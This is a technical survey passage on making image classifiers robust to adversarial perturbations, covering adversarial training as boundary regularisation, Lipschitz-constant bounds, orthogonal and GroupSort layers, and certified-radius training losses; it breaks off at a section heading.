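In adversarial training, the perturbation budget ε controls how heavily a long decision boundary is penalised, as λ does in a classical penalty. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. A winding boundary of length 5 classifies all of them correctly, and a straight boundary of length 1 misclassifies 3%. Ordinary training would choose the winding boundary. At ε = 0.01, adversarial training would choose the straight one, because about 10% of the inputs lie close enough to the winding boundary to be pushed across it, whereas the straight boundary's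 error under attack is at most about 5%. At ε = 0.001, it would choose the winding boundary, whose error under attack is about 1%, compared with at least 3% for the straight one.

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) studies the limit as the budget goes to zero. The perimeter then becomes the ordinary length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of the data when that density is continuous. Under further conditions, adversarial training converges to the classifier with the shortest weighted boundary among those with the lowest ordinary error. This is total variation again, since the total variation of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a boundary is the boundary's length.

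These results assume that the classifier can be any function, whereas a real network can represent only some functions and is trained with cross-entropy. They still indicate where the smoothing acts. A boundary through a region without data adds nothing to the penalty. With a finite training set, the penalty is zero once the boundary is at least ε from every correctly classified training example, even if it passes close to future test images.

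Robust networks seem to have poorly placed decision boundaries away from ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On average, seventeen other adversarially trained networks agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were selected to be difficult for such networks, so the gap is probably smaller on typical images.

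### Deep networks as control problems

For deep residual networks, García Trillos and García Trillos translate the gradient penalty into the language of control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input. With very many layers, one can treat the layer number as time t and describe the path of an input x by

dX/dt = f(X, θₜ), starting at X₀ = x.

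Training chooses the weights θₜ to minimise a cost at the final time, much as an engineer chooses a rocket's thrust during a flight.

Let pₜ be the derivative of the final loss with respect to Xₜ. It satisfies a second equation, dp/dt = −(∂f/∂X)ᵀp, solved backwards from the output, and p₀ is the input gradient. Penalising the gradient therefore means controlling two linked systems, Xₜ and pₜ, with ε‖p₀‖_* added to the training objective. This increases the number of variables only by a constant factor, whatever the size of the image. Pontryagin's standard optimality conditions from control theory then lead to a family of training algorithms that includes double backpropagation.

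The control view also led to *You Only Propagate Once*, which reduces the computation needed for the attack by confining the inner search to the first layer, so that most attack steps avoid a full pass through the network. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.8% in a late-2020 snapshot of the RobustBench leaderboard, compared with 44.0% for the original network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Larger budgets

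A gradient penalty depends on the gradient at the image, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so the two differ if the gradient changes within the budget. Mądry and colleagues observed that as the budget grew, the perturbations PGD found aligned less with the gradient at the image, and some pointed against it.

The slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly when a neuron switches on or off. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network is an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix F and adds a constant. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, show that when one neuron switches off, F becomes F − cbᵀ. The vector b describes how the neuron's input depends on the image, and c describes how the scores depend on the neuron's output. If both vectors are long, switching off that one neuron can change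 the slope greatly.

If the border lies between the image and the edge of the budget, the gradient at the image does not reflect the slope beyond the border. The previous section described this weakness of gradient penalties. The second derivative at the image is zero, so it does not reflect the change in slope either. The theorem of García Trillos and García Trillos requires a twice-differentiable network, so it does not cover this case.

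### When one-step training fails

If adversarial training were only a gradient penalty, one attack step would be enough. One step often is enough, but one-step training can also collapse suddenly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) at four budgets. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

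| Training | Smallest budget | Second | Third | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (N-FGSM) | 22.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| One step, modified to prevent collapse (N-AAER) | 22.9% | 14.7% | 10.4% | 3.5% |
| Ten steps (PGD) | 23.8% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 4.1% |

One-step training fell about a point or less behind ten-step training at the three smaller budgets, then lost all its robustness at the largest.

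For example, let the loss at distance d from an image, in the direction of the attack, be 400·d·(0.1 − d), with an attack budget of 0.1. The slope at the image is 40, so a linear approximation predicts a loss of 4 at the edge of the budget. The actual loss there is zero, so training on that point has no loss to reduce. But halfway to the edge the loss is 1, and an attacker who takes smaller steps will find it. A gradient penalty would have penalised the slope of 40. One-step training and the gradient penalty therefore have similar effects only while the loss is nearly linear, and one-step training does nothing to keep it that way.

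Johnson and Rim describe two fixes from earlier work. One combines a random starting point with a learning rate that rises and then falls. The other penalises gradients that differ in direction at nearby points, which directly discourages the kind of bend in the example.

### Training without a search

Johnson and Rim removed the search. They use the fact that applying ReLU to a vector z gives the same result as multiplying z by I − vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector that depends on z. Substituting this for every ReLU splits a network of L layers into a fixed affine map and an input-dependent part that responds to at most L − 1 directions in the input. The forward pass already produces the values needed to compute these directions, and training penalises the response along them.

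The directions do affect whether attacks succeed. On handwritten digits, removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%.

Training with the penalty took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, 8.7 times less than 40-step adversarial training. It matched the robustness of 40-step training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, and that of three-step training up to 2%. For larger perturbations it was less robust. This is what we would expect if a local penalty can replace the search for adversarial examples only while the network behaves almost linearly. The experiments used only small images of digits, and the range could be narrower for photographs.

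### What gives adversarial training its lead

The late-2020 RobustBench snapshot allows a rough comparison of penalties that use different amounts of information about the area around an image. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the curvature penalty CURE, which compares gradients one step apart, reached 38.5% robust accuracy. A one-step adversarial method with the same architecture reached 43.2%. The penalty on local linearity errors, which covers the region within the budget, reached 52.8% with a larger network. The best network adversarially trained without extra data reached 57.1%, but it was larger still.

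Differences in architecture and training make these figures hard to compare exactly, but they suggest that adversarial training's advantage comes mainly from measuring the loss away from the image. This explanation also fits the ImageNet results in the previous section, where a gradient penalty almost matched adversarial training on small perturbations but lagged on larger ones. The min-max form itself does not seem essential, since a penalty that covers the same region recovers much of the benefit. However, the local linearity method also needs a few search steps, so the two approaches are not entirely distinct.

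### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training remains the basis of the strongest networks on RobustBench. The table shows the leaders as *VanillaBench* listed them in July 2026.

| Images | Budget | Network | No attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
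| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All four also use MeanSparse, which is applied after adversarial training and suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been large but is slowing. From the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' network, the best robust accuracy rose to 65.9% by late 2020, and it has gained less than 10 points since. (A later section takes up how much of the gain came from more data and larger networks.)

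Recent work on ImageNet still relies on similar networks. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues chose four for their high robustness, all trained against three-step PGD attacks. On a sample of 1,000 images at 4/255, AutoAttack left Swin-L with 62.3% accuracy, ConvNeXt-L with 60.1%, ViT-B/16 with 49.7% and ResNet-101 with 42.2%. The sampling error is about 1.5 points, so the Swin-L result is indistinguishable from the leaderboard's best.

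## How is a network built with a known Lipschitz constant?

Gradient penalties and adversarial training constrain a network only at or near its training images, so neither gives a guarantee for a new image. A known Lipschitz constant does, because it applies to every pair of inputs. Together with the margin at any image, it gives a distance within which the label cannot change. Ordinary training leaves the constant unknown, but one can try to compute it afterwards or design the layers so that it is known from the start. Distances below are ℓ2 unless another norm is named.

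### Multiplying the constants of the layers

The product of the weight matrices' largest singular values is the estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant that takes the least computation, but it can be far too high. For example, if one layer multiplies its input by diag(10, 0.1) and the next multiplies the result by diag(0.1, 10), each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100. Together, the two layers return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Adding a ReLU between them changes neither the bound nor the true constant.

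Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap between the product and the steepest slope on small networks with two inputs, where a grid search can find that slope fairly reliably. For a ten-layer network, the product was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17.1. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the product was 36 million.

They also calculated how much misalignment could contribute to this excess. If each matrix has one dominant singular value and its singular vectors point in random directions, each activation layer passes on only about 1/π of the growth that the product assumes. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the bound would be too high by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. Their improved bound, SeqLip, accounts for misalignment by treating neighbouring layers in pairs. It reduced 19,248 to 2,463 and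 the AlexNet figure to about 5 million, which is still much too large for a useful guarantee.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is impractical. At any input, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network is M₂DM₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this product over all on-off patterns that some input can produce, and 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so a method that was fast on all such networks would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

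### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, an intermediate method that uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices.

Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let uᵢ be the resulting difference in what enters neuron i, and vᵢ the difference in what leaves it. The slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so vᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, and vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP discards all other information about the activation. For a network with one hidden layer, it looks for positive numbers λᵢ and the smallest L such that

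‖Δy‖² + 2 Σ λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ L²‖Δx‖²

for every Δx and every v, where Δy is the difference in the output. Since the sum cannot be negative, L is a valid Lipschitz constant.

With a ReLU between the two diagonal layers above, setting λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 100 proves that L = 1, because the left side minus the right side is then −(Δx₁ − 0.1v₁)² − (Δx₂ − 10v₂)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore finds the true constant, whereas the product gives 100.

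The version with one λ per neuron gave tighter bounds than the earlier methods that Fazlyab and colleagues tested on networks with five hidden layers trained on handwritten digits. They also found that adversarial training lowered the bound, so training near the images does affect the global constant to some extent. A still more accurate version, which also links pairs of neurons, is unsound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) points out that later work found counterexamples to it.

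The main limitation is computing time. With one λ per neuron, a single hidden layer of 500 neurons took 5 seconds and one of 3,000 neurons took 12 minutes. One can split a deep network into short blocks and multiply their bounds, but this brings back some of the looseness. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) breaks the large matrix condition into smaller ones without losing accuracy. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product.

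Using such a bound during training is harder still, because the weights change at every step. The first method of ul Abdeen and colleagues does this, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For larger networks, they split the condition into one per layer. The best value for each layer's condition is the square of that layer's largest singular value, and these singular values are the factors of the product bound.

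### Why orthogonal matrices help

Most designers therefore still bound the network's constant by the product of its layers' constants, and choose layers for which this bound is accurate. They usually give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. The value 1 is a convention, because rescaling the scores does not change the predicted label.

Scaling down the weights is not enough, because it leaves the bound just as loose. Dividing both diagonal matrices by 10 gives diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1), which lowers the bound to 1, but the two layers together now multiply every input by 0.01. All margins shrink by the same factor, so a guarantee based on a constant of 1 understates the distance to the decision boundary by a factor of 100.

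Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means that all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact however many are multiplied together. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observe in *LipNeXt* that even layers that only cap the singular values at 1 tend to become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

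### Pulling the weights towards orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F² to the loss for each weight matrix. Brau and colleagues show that with β and the learning rate both equal to ½, a gradient step on this penalty alone is

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This is the Björck step, a standard way to find the nearest orthogonal matrix. It leaves the singular vectors unchanged and replaces each singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Close to 1, each step roughly squares the remaining error. Very small singular values take longer because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about ten steps.

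In training, each update for the classification loss moves the matrix away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrective steps. The resulting matrix is only approximately orthogonal, and small deviations multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers has a largest singular value of 1.02, the product is about 2.7. A designer can compute this product after training, but the penalty does not fix it in advance.

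### Making every choice of parameters valid

A reparameterisation removes the conflict between the penalty and the loss. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a matrix θ without restriction, and the layer uses a weight matrix W computed from θ by a formula that ensures W has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. After training, one can usually store W and discard the formula.

The table shows common choices for a square θ. A is θ − θᵀ, and D is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of the absolute values of θᵀθ.

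| Method | Weight matrix W | Singular values of W |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ divided by its largest singular value | Largest is 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | All are 1 |
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | All are 1 |
| Polar factor | θ(θᵀθ)^(−½) | All are 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | θD^(−½) | At most 1 |

Spectral normalisation takes little compute but preserves the ratios between singular values, so diag(10, 0.1) becomes diag(1, 0.01). It also needs an estimate of the largest singular value, usually from the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by θᵀθ until it lines up with the direction θ stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that this estimate approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore understates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the guaranteed robustness. Gram iteration gives an upper bound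 instead.

The Cayley transform and the exponential both rely on A changing sign when transposed. Such a matrix has imaginary eigenvalues ia, which the two methods map to (1 − ia)/(1 + ia) and e^(ia), both of absolute value 1. In two dimensions both methods produce rotations. If A has entries 1 and −1 off the diagonal, the exponential rotates by one radian, about 57 degrees, and the Cayley transform by 90 degrees.

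AOL rescales each column of θ, which avoids matrix inverses and long series. If the columns are perpendicular, as in diag(10, 0.1), the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal. Otherwise, it shrinks inputs in some directions. For columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), its singular values are 1 and 0.41.

### Residual layers

If all one knows about a residual layer, x + F(x), is that F has a constant of 1, the layer might double a distance. Dividing each layer by 2 would restore the bound but weaken the signal. The convex potential layer (CPL) instead chooses a correction for which a better bound holds:

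x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W.

The slope of this layer is I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW, where D again records which neurons are on. The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the slope lie between −1 and 1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz for any W and b. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) describes this layer as a step of gradient descent on a convex function. Such a step never moves two points further apart if the step size is small enough, and 2/‖W‖² is the largest step size for which this is guaranteed.

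When the input is a single number, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has a slope of size 1 on both sides of zero. A later variant, SLL, replaces ‖W‖² with a diagonal matrix like AOL's, so it doesn't need to estimate the largest singular value.

### Keeping the optimiser on the orthogonal matrices

Every reparameterisation puts extra computation inside the network, and training has to differentiate through it at each step. Hu and colleagues move the constraint into the optimiser. LipNeXt, their image classifier, starts with orthogonal matrices and updates each of them by

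W ← W·exp(A),

where A is small and changes sign when transposed. To find A, the optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. Since exp(A) is orthogonal, so is the new W.

Computing a matrix exponential is normally slow, but a few terms of its series are enough for the small steps used to train large networks. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, adds one or two terms for larger steps, and computes the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1. Below that norm, an update needs at most five additional matrix multiplications. Applying the exponential to θ itself, as in the table, takes a longer series because θ − θᵀ can be large.

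Cutting off the series introduces a slight error. For a rotation in two dimensions at the limit of 0.05, the shortest series lengthens every vector by about 2 parts in 10 million. Ten thousand such updates would lengthen it by about 0.2%. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

LipNeXt also adapts a common method of steadying training, which moves the weights halfway back to an earlier state every few steps. The midpoint between two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the midpoint between no rotation and a quarter turn is a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the recent values of A and applies half of their sum to the earlier matrix. Dropping either safeguard slightly reduced the network's certified accuracy.

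### Handling convolutions

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. It is a linear map, but for 64 channels at 32 by 32 positions, its full matrix has more than 4 billion entries, most of them zero or repeated. The singular values of the kernel are not those of the full matrix, so making the kernel orthogonal does not guarantee that the convolution is orthogonal.

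Scaman and Virmaux found a way to run the power method without writing out the matrix. If f is the layer and M its matrix, the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² is MᵀMx, which any deep learning library can compute by automatic differentiation. The power method then gives the largest singular value, which is enough for spectral normalisation.

Controlling all the singular values is easier in terms of frequencies. If the kernel wraps around at the edges of the image, the Fourier transform splits the convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, with as many rows and columns as there are channels. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when none of these matrices has a singular value above 1. With a single channel, each matrix is a number. For example, the kernel (½, ½), which averages neighbouring pixels, multiplies uniform brightness by 1 and an alternating pattern of light and dark pixels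 by 0, so it is 1-Lipschitz but erases the finest detail.

Applying the Cayley transform to the matrix at every frequency gives an orthogonal convolution, but the new kernel is usually as large as the image. These networks therefore multiply in the frequency domain, so each layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse even after training.

Other methods keep the kernel small. BCOP builds an orthogonal convolution from several simple orthogonal pieces, and AOL rescales the input channels. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series to the convolution itself, and must recompute the series for every image because no small kernel gives the same result.

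### Shifts in place of convolutions

The only convolutions in LipNeXt shift an image by one pixel. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel and wrap around at the image's edges. When the image is at least twice as wide and high as the kernel, as is usual, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. They state the theorem without any condition on size, but it can fail on smaller images. On a circular row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances.

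Each block of the network works as follows:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the list of channel values at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels one pixel up, and the same share down, left and right. The other three quarters stay in place.
4. It multiplies by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation.

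After the last block, the network computes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all positions, which is also a 1-Lipschitz operation.

The shifts are the only way for information to move between positions within a block. Without them, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because no channel then keeps information about its original position.

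The design makes much larger networks practical. Most earlier 1-Lipschitz classifiers had at most 32 million weights, whereas Hu and colleagues trained versions with one and two billion. On the same eight processors, the one-billion version took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. BRONet, a network with 86 million weights that uses Fourier transforms, took 10.5 minutes. (The next section covers the accuracy that such networks can guarantee.)

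### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

Orthogonal weights make the bound exact only if the activations also preserve lengths. Backpropagation through a ReLU layer sets the gradient entries for inactive neurons to zero. This can only shorten the gradient, and the layers it passes through next cannot restore its length because their Lipschitz constants are also at most 1.

For example, an ordinary network can compute the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer multiplies x by the column (1, −1) and the second by the row (1, 1), and each has norm √2. Scaling both to norm 1 gives ½|x|, which has half the slope that the constraint allows.

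*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks whose weight matrices have singular values of at most 1 and whose activations act on each neuron separately, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. It proves that if such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. The theorem covers ReLU and sigmoid activations, so a nonlinear network that uses them with these weight matrices must have a gradient shorter than 1 over part of its input space.

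Trained networks show signs of this compromise. When Anil and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the steepest slope they measured in the ReLU network was only about 8. In the worst case, about 10% of the ReLUs in a constrained network were on for every training image, so they acted linearly on those images.

The proposed remedy is GroupSort, an activation function that divides the neurons in a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort replaces (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)) and is called MaxMin. A network can compute |x| by multiplying x by the column (1, −1)/√2, applying MaxMin to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and multiplying by the row (1, −1)/√2. Both weight vectors have norm 1, and the signal and gradient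 keep their length throughout.

Anil and colleagues compared activations on a task that requires the maximum allowed slope. They chose pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 1 and trained each network to maximise the difference between its average outputs on the two. A 1-Lipschitz function can achieve a difference of at most 1, and the best such function is shaped like a cone. The FullSort activation treats the whole layer as one group.

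| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The task suits FullSort, but Anil and colleagues found that FullSort was often harder to train than MaxMin on other tasks. A classifier also does not need a slope of 1 everywhere, so the differences are probably smaller in practice.

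LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Hu and colleagues show that with half the channels instead, it equals MaxMin with a rotation before and after it, and so has the same expressive power as MaxMin. The designer can adjust how nonlinear the activation is by changing the share of channels.

### Which functions can these networks represent?

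A 1-Lipschitz network obviously cannot imitate a steeper function. Whether it can approximate every function that does obey the limit depends on the architecture. Anil and colleagues proved a general criterion. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all others on a closed and bounded set if it meets two conditions:

- for any two functions in the family, it also contains their maximum and their minimum;
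- for any two points, it contains a function that takes any pair of values there that the Lipschitz limit permits.

GroupSort networks with suitable weights meet both conditions. Placing two networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs satisfies the first, and a linear function satisfies the second. *Sandwich Slice* (2026) reports that later work showed such networks can exactly represent every piecewise-linear function within the Lipschitz limit, and gave bounds on the size they need.

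However, the proof does not cover the orthogonal networks described above, because it limits each row of a weight matrix separately. Each row of the first matrix has an ℓ2 norm of 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices add up to 1. Two networks placed side by side still meet these limits, but can exceed a limit of 1 on singular values. For example, stacking the matrix (1) on a copy of itself gives a column of norm √2. In experiments, Anil and colleagues found no function that MaxMin networks with limited singular values failed to approximate, but they left open whether one exists.

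Murari and colleagues recovered the result for residual networks with ReLU, using the fact that a single residual layer can compute MaxMin. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and no bias, the formula x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx) adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to the first number and subtracts it from the second, which gives the maximum and the minimum. The theorem of Anil and colleagues does not rule this out, because the term x bypasses the ReLU.

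The first theorem allows any width and depth. It requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz without limiting the first matrix separately, a condition that is difficult to enforce in training. Existing residual designs limit the first matrix to norm 1, and the theorem does not show that they can still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

The second theorem fixes this by inserting more linear maps between the residual layers and giving an explicit limit for every part. The network needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The construction uses the fact that any piecewise-linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. Of the d + 3 neurons, d carry a copy of the input from layer to layer, two compare the current pair of values, and one stores the largest minimum so far. The depth grows with the number of linear pieces, which could be extremely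 large for a function that classifies photographs.

Both theorems concern functions with a single output, but a classifier outputs one score per class. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that their first kind of network can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating network itself might have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Anil and colleagues cover several outputs for the ℓ∞ norm. Brau and colleagues regard the case of several outputs as open for the ℓ2 norm.

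### Why attention has no finite constant

Transformers process an image or a text as a list of vectors called tokens. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over all tokens. The weights depend on dot products between the tokens, after multiplication by learned matrices. Since the inputs determine both the weights and the values being averaged, the output can change faster and faster as the tokens grow in magnitude.

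Suppose each token is a single number and all the learned matrices are 1. The weight that a token with value x gives to one with value y is then proportional to e^(xy). Take three tokens with values 0, R and −R. The first gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If its value rises slightly, it gives more weight to R and less to −R, and its output changes at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. This rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. On a bounded set of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, attention has a finite constant, but it may be too large to use.

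The standard remedy is to replace the dot product. A 2021 proposal uses the negative squared distance between tokens, which makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound on its Lipschitz constant increases with the number of tokens. LipsFormer, from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two tokens rather than their lengths. It also replaces layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each token by the spread of its entries, so it can magnify differences without limit as that spread approaches zero.

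Brau and colleagues observe that such designs have served mainly to make training more stable. As of 2026, they know of no transformer with guarantees at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses other ideas from recent transformers, such as learned position values and very simple mixing between positions, but omits attention because its Lipschitz constant is difficult to control.

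## How much robustness can Lipschitz-constrained networks guarantee?

The margin at an image and the network's Lipschitz constant together set a minimum distance that an attacker must move the image to change its predicted label. Distances are again ℓ2 unless another norm is named.

Suppose a perturbation δ changes the list of scores by a vector c. With a Lipschitz constant of L, ‖c‖ is at most L‖δ‖. To change the label, c has to close the margin M between the top score and the runner-up. The most efficient way is to lower the top score by ‖c‖/√2 and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which shrinks the margin by √2‖c‖. The label therefore stays the same as long as

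‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

All other classes have even lower scores, so the same limit applies to them. The right-hand side is called the certified radius, and computing it takes a single pass through the network.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) sharpen the formula by bounding the slope of the margin directly instead of using √2 L. If the last layer computes two scores with the weight rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the difference between the scores has the weight row (0.2, −0.6), which has length 0.63. The general formula would use √2 times the matrix's largest singular value, or 1.90, so the sharper version triples the radius.

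### Why a large margin proves nothing

Brau and colleagues compare the ResNet-56 described earlier with a 1-Lipschitz network on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ResNet's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, so by the formula its margin is only 0.24 × √2, or about 0.34. Although this margin is a thirtieth of the ResNet's, the 1-Lipschitz network's label is guaranteed to stay the same over more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's label changes.

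The ResNet's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100. Without an upper limit on that constant, the margin of 10.2 does not guarantee robustness within any distance of the input.

The certified radius can also be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. The two are equal only if the margin shrinks at the fastest rate the Lipschitz bound permits all the way to the boundary.

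### Training for margin

A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has correct but useless certificates, so the training loss has to enlarge the margins. The most direct choice is the hinge loss,

max(0, √2 L ε − M),

where M is now the lead of the correct class, negative if the network is wrong. The loss reaches zero exactly when the network certifies the correct label at the budget ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a common budget, the required margin is 0.2.

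A smoother alternative subtracts an offset m from the score of the correct class, divides all scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting cross-entropy by t. With two classes, this gives

t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As t goes to zero, the expression becomes max(0, m − M), which is the hinge loss if m = √2 L ε. At higher temperatures, increasing the margin of an image that already meets the target lowers the loss more. With m = 0.2 and an image whose margin is 0.4, raising the margin by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.003 at t = 0.25, but by almost nothing at t = 0.01. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii and reduce accuracy on clean images.

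Leino and colleagues instead add an extra class to the network, meaning "not locally robust", and call the result a GloRo Net. The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 L ε (or the sharper bound in place of √2 L), so it is the highest score whenever the margin is too small for a certificate. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with one more class. The classifier abstains near every decision boundary. If it uses a budget of ε/2, two inputs within ε of each other cannot receive different labels, because the point halfway between them would need both labels. The EMMA loss, used to train LipNeXt, extends this approach by adapting the offset to each image's closest competing class.

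Margins cannot all grow at once. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their certified radii add up to at most d, since otherwise some point between them would have two labels. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, criticise an earlier loss that rewarded every increase in margin equally, however large the margin already was. For their network, BRONet, they use

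−T (1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after applying an offset and a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β fades out images that are already safe. With β = 1, it halves the loss at p = 0.5 and divides it by 100 at p = 0.99.

Lai and colleagues also support the idea with a theorem on the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks, but its bound is too loose to matter here. For CIFAR-10 images with a norm of about 28 and L = 1, the bound rules out only margins above about 56, while certification at a radius of 36/255 needs a margin of about 0.2.

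This logit-annealing loss has a modest measured benefit. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284, while the earlier loss reached 0.275 with a wider spread. On ImageNet, changing only the loss of an older network raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. On CIFAR-10, the larger BRONet gained 0.4 points at 36/255 but lost 0.5 points at 108/255.

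### Choosing the constant

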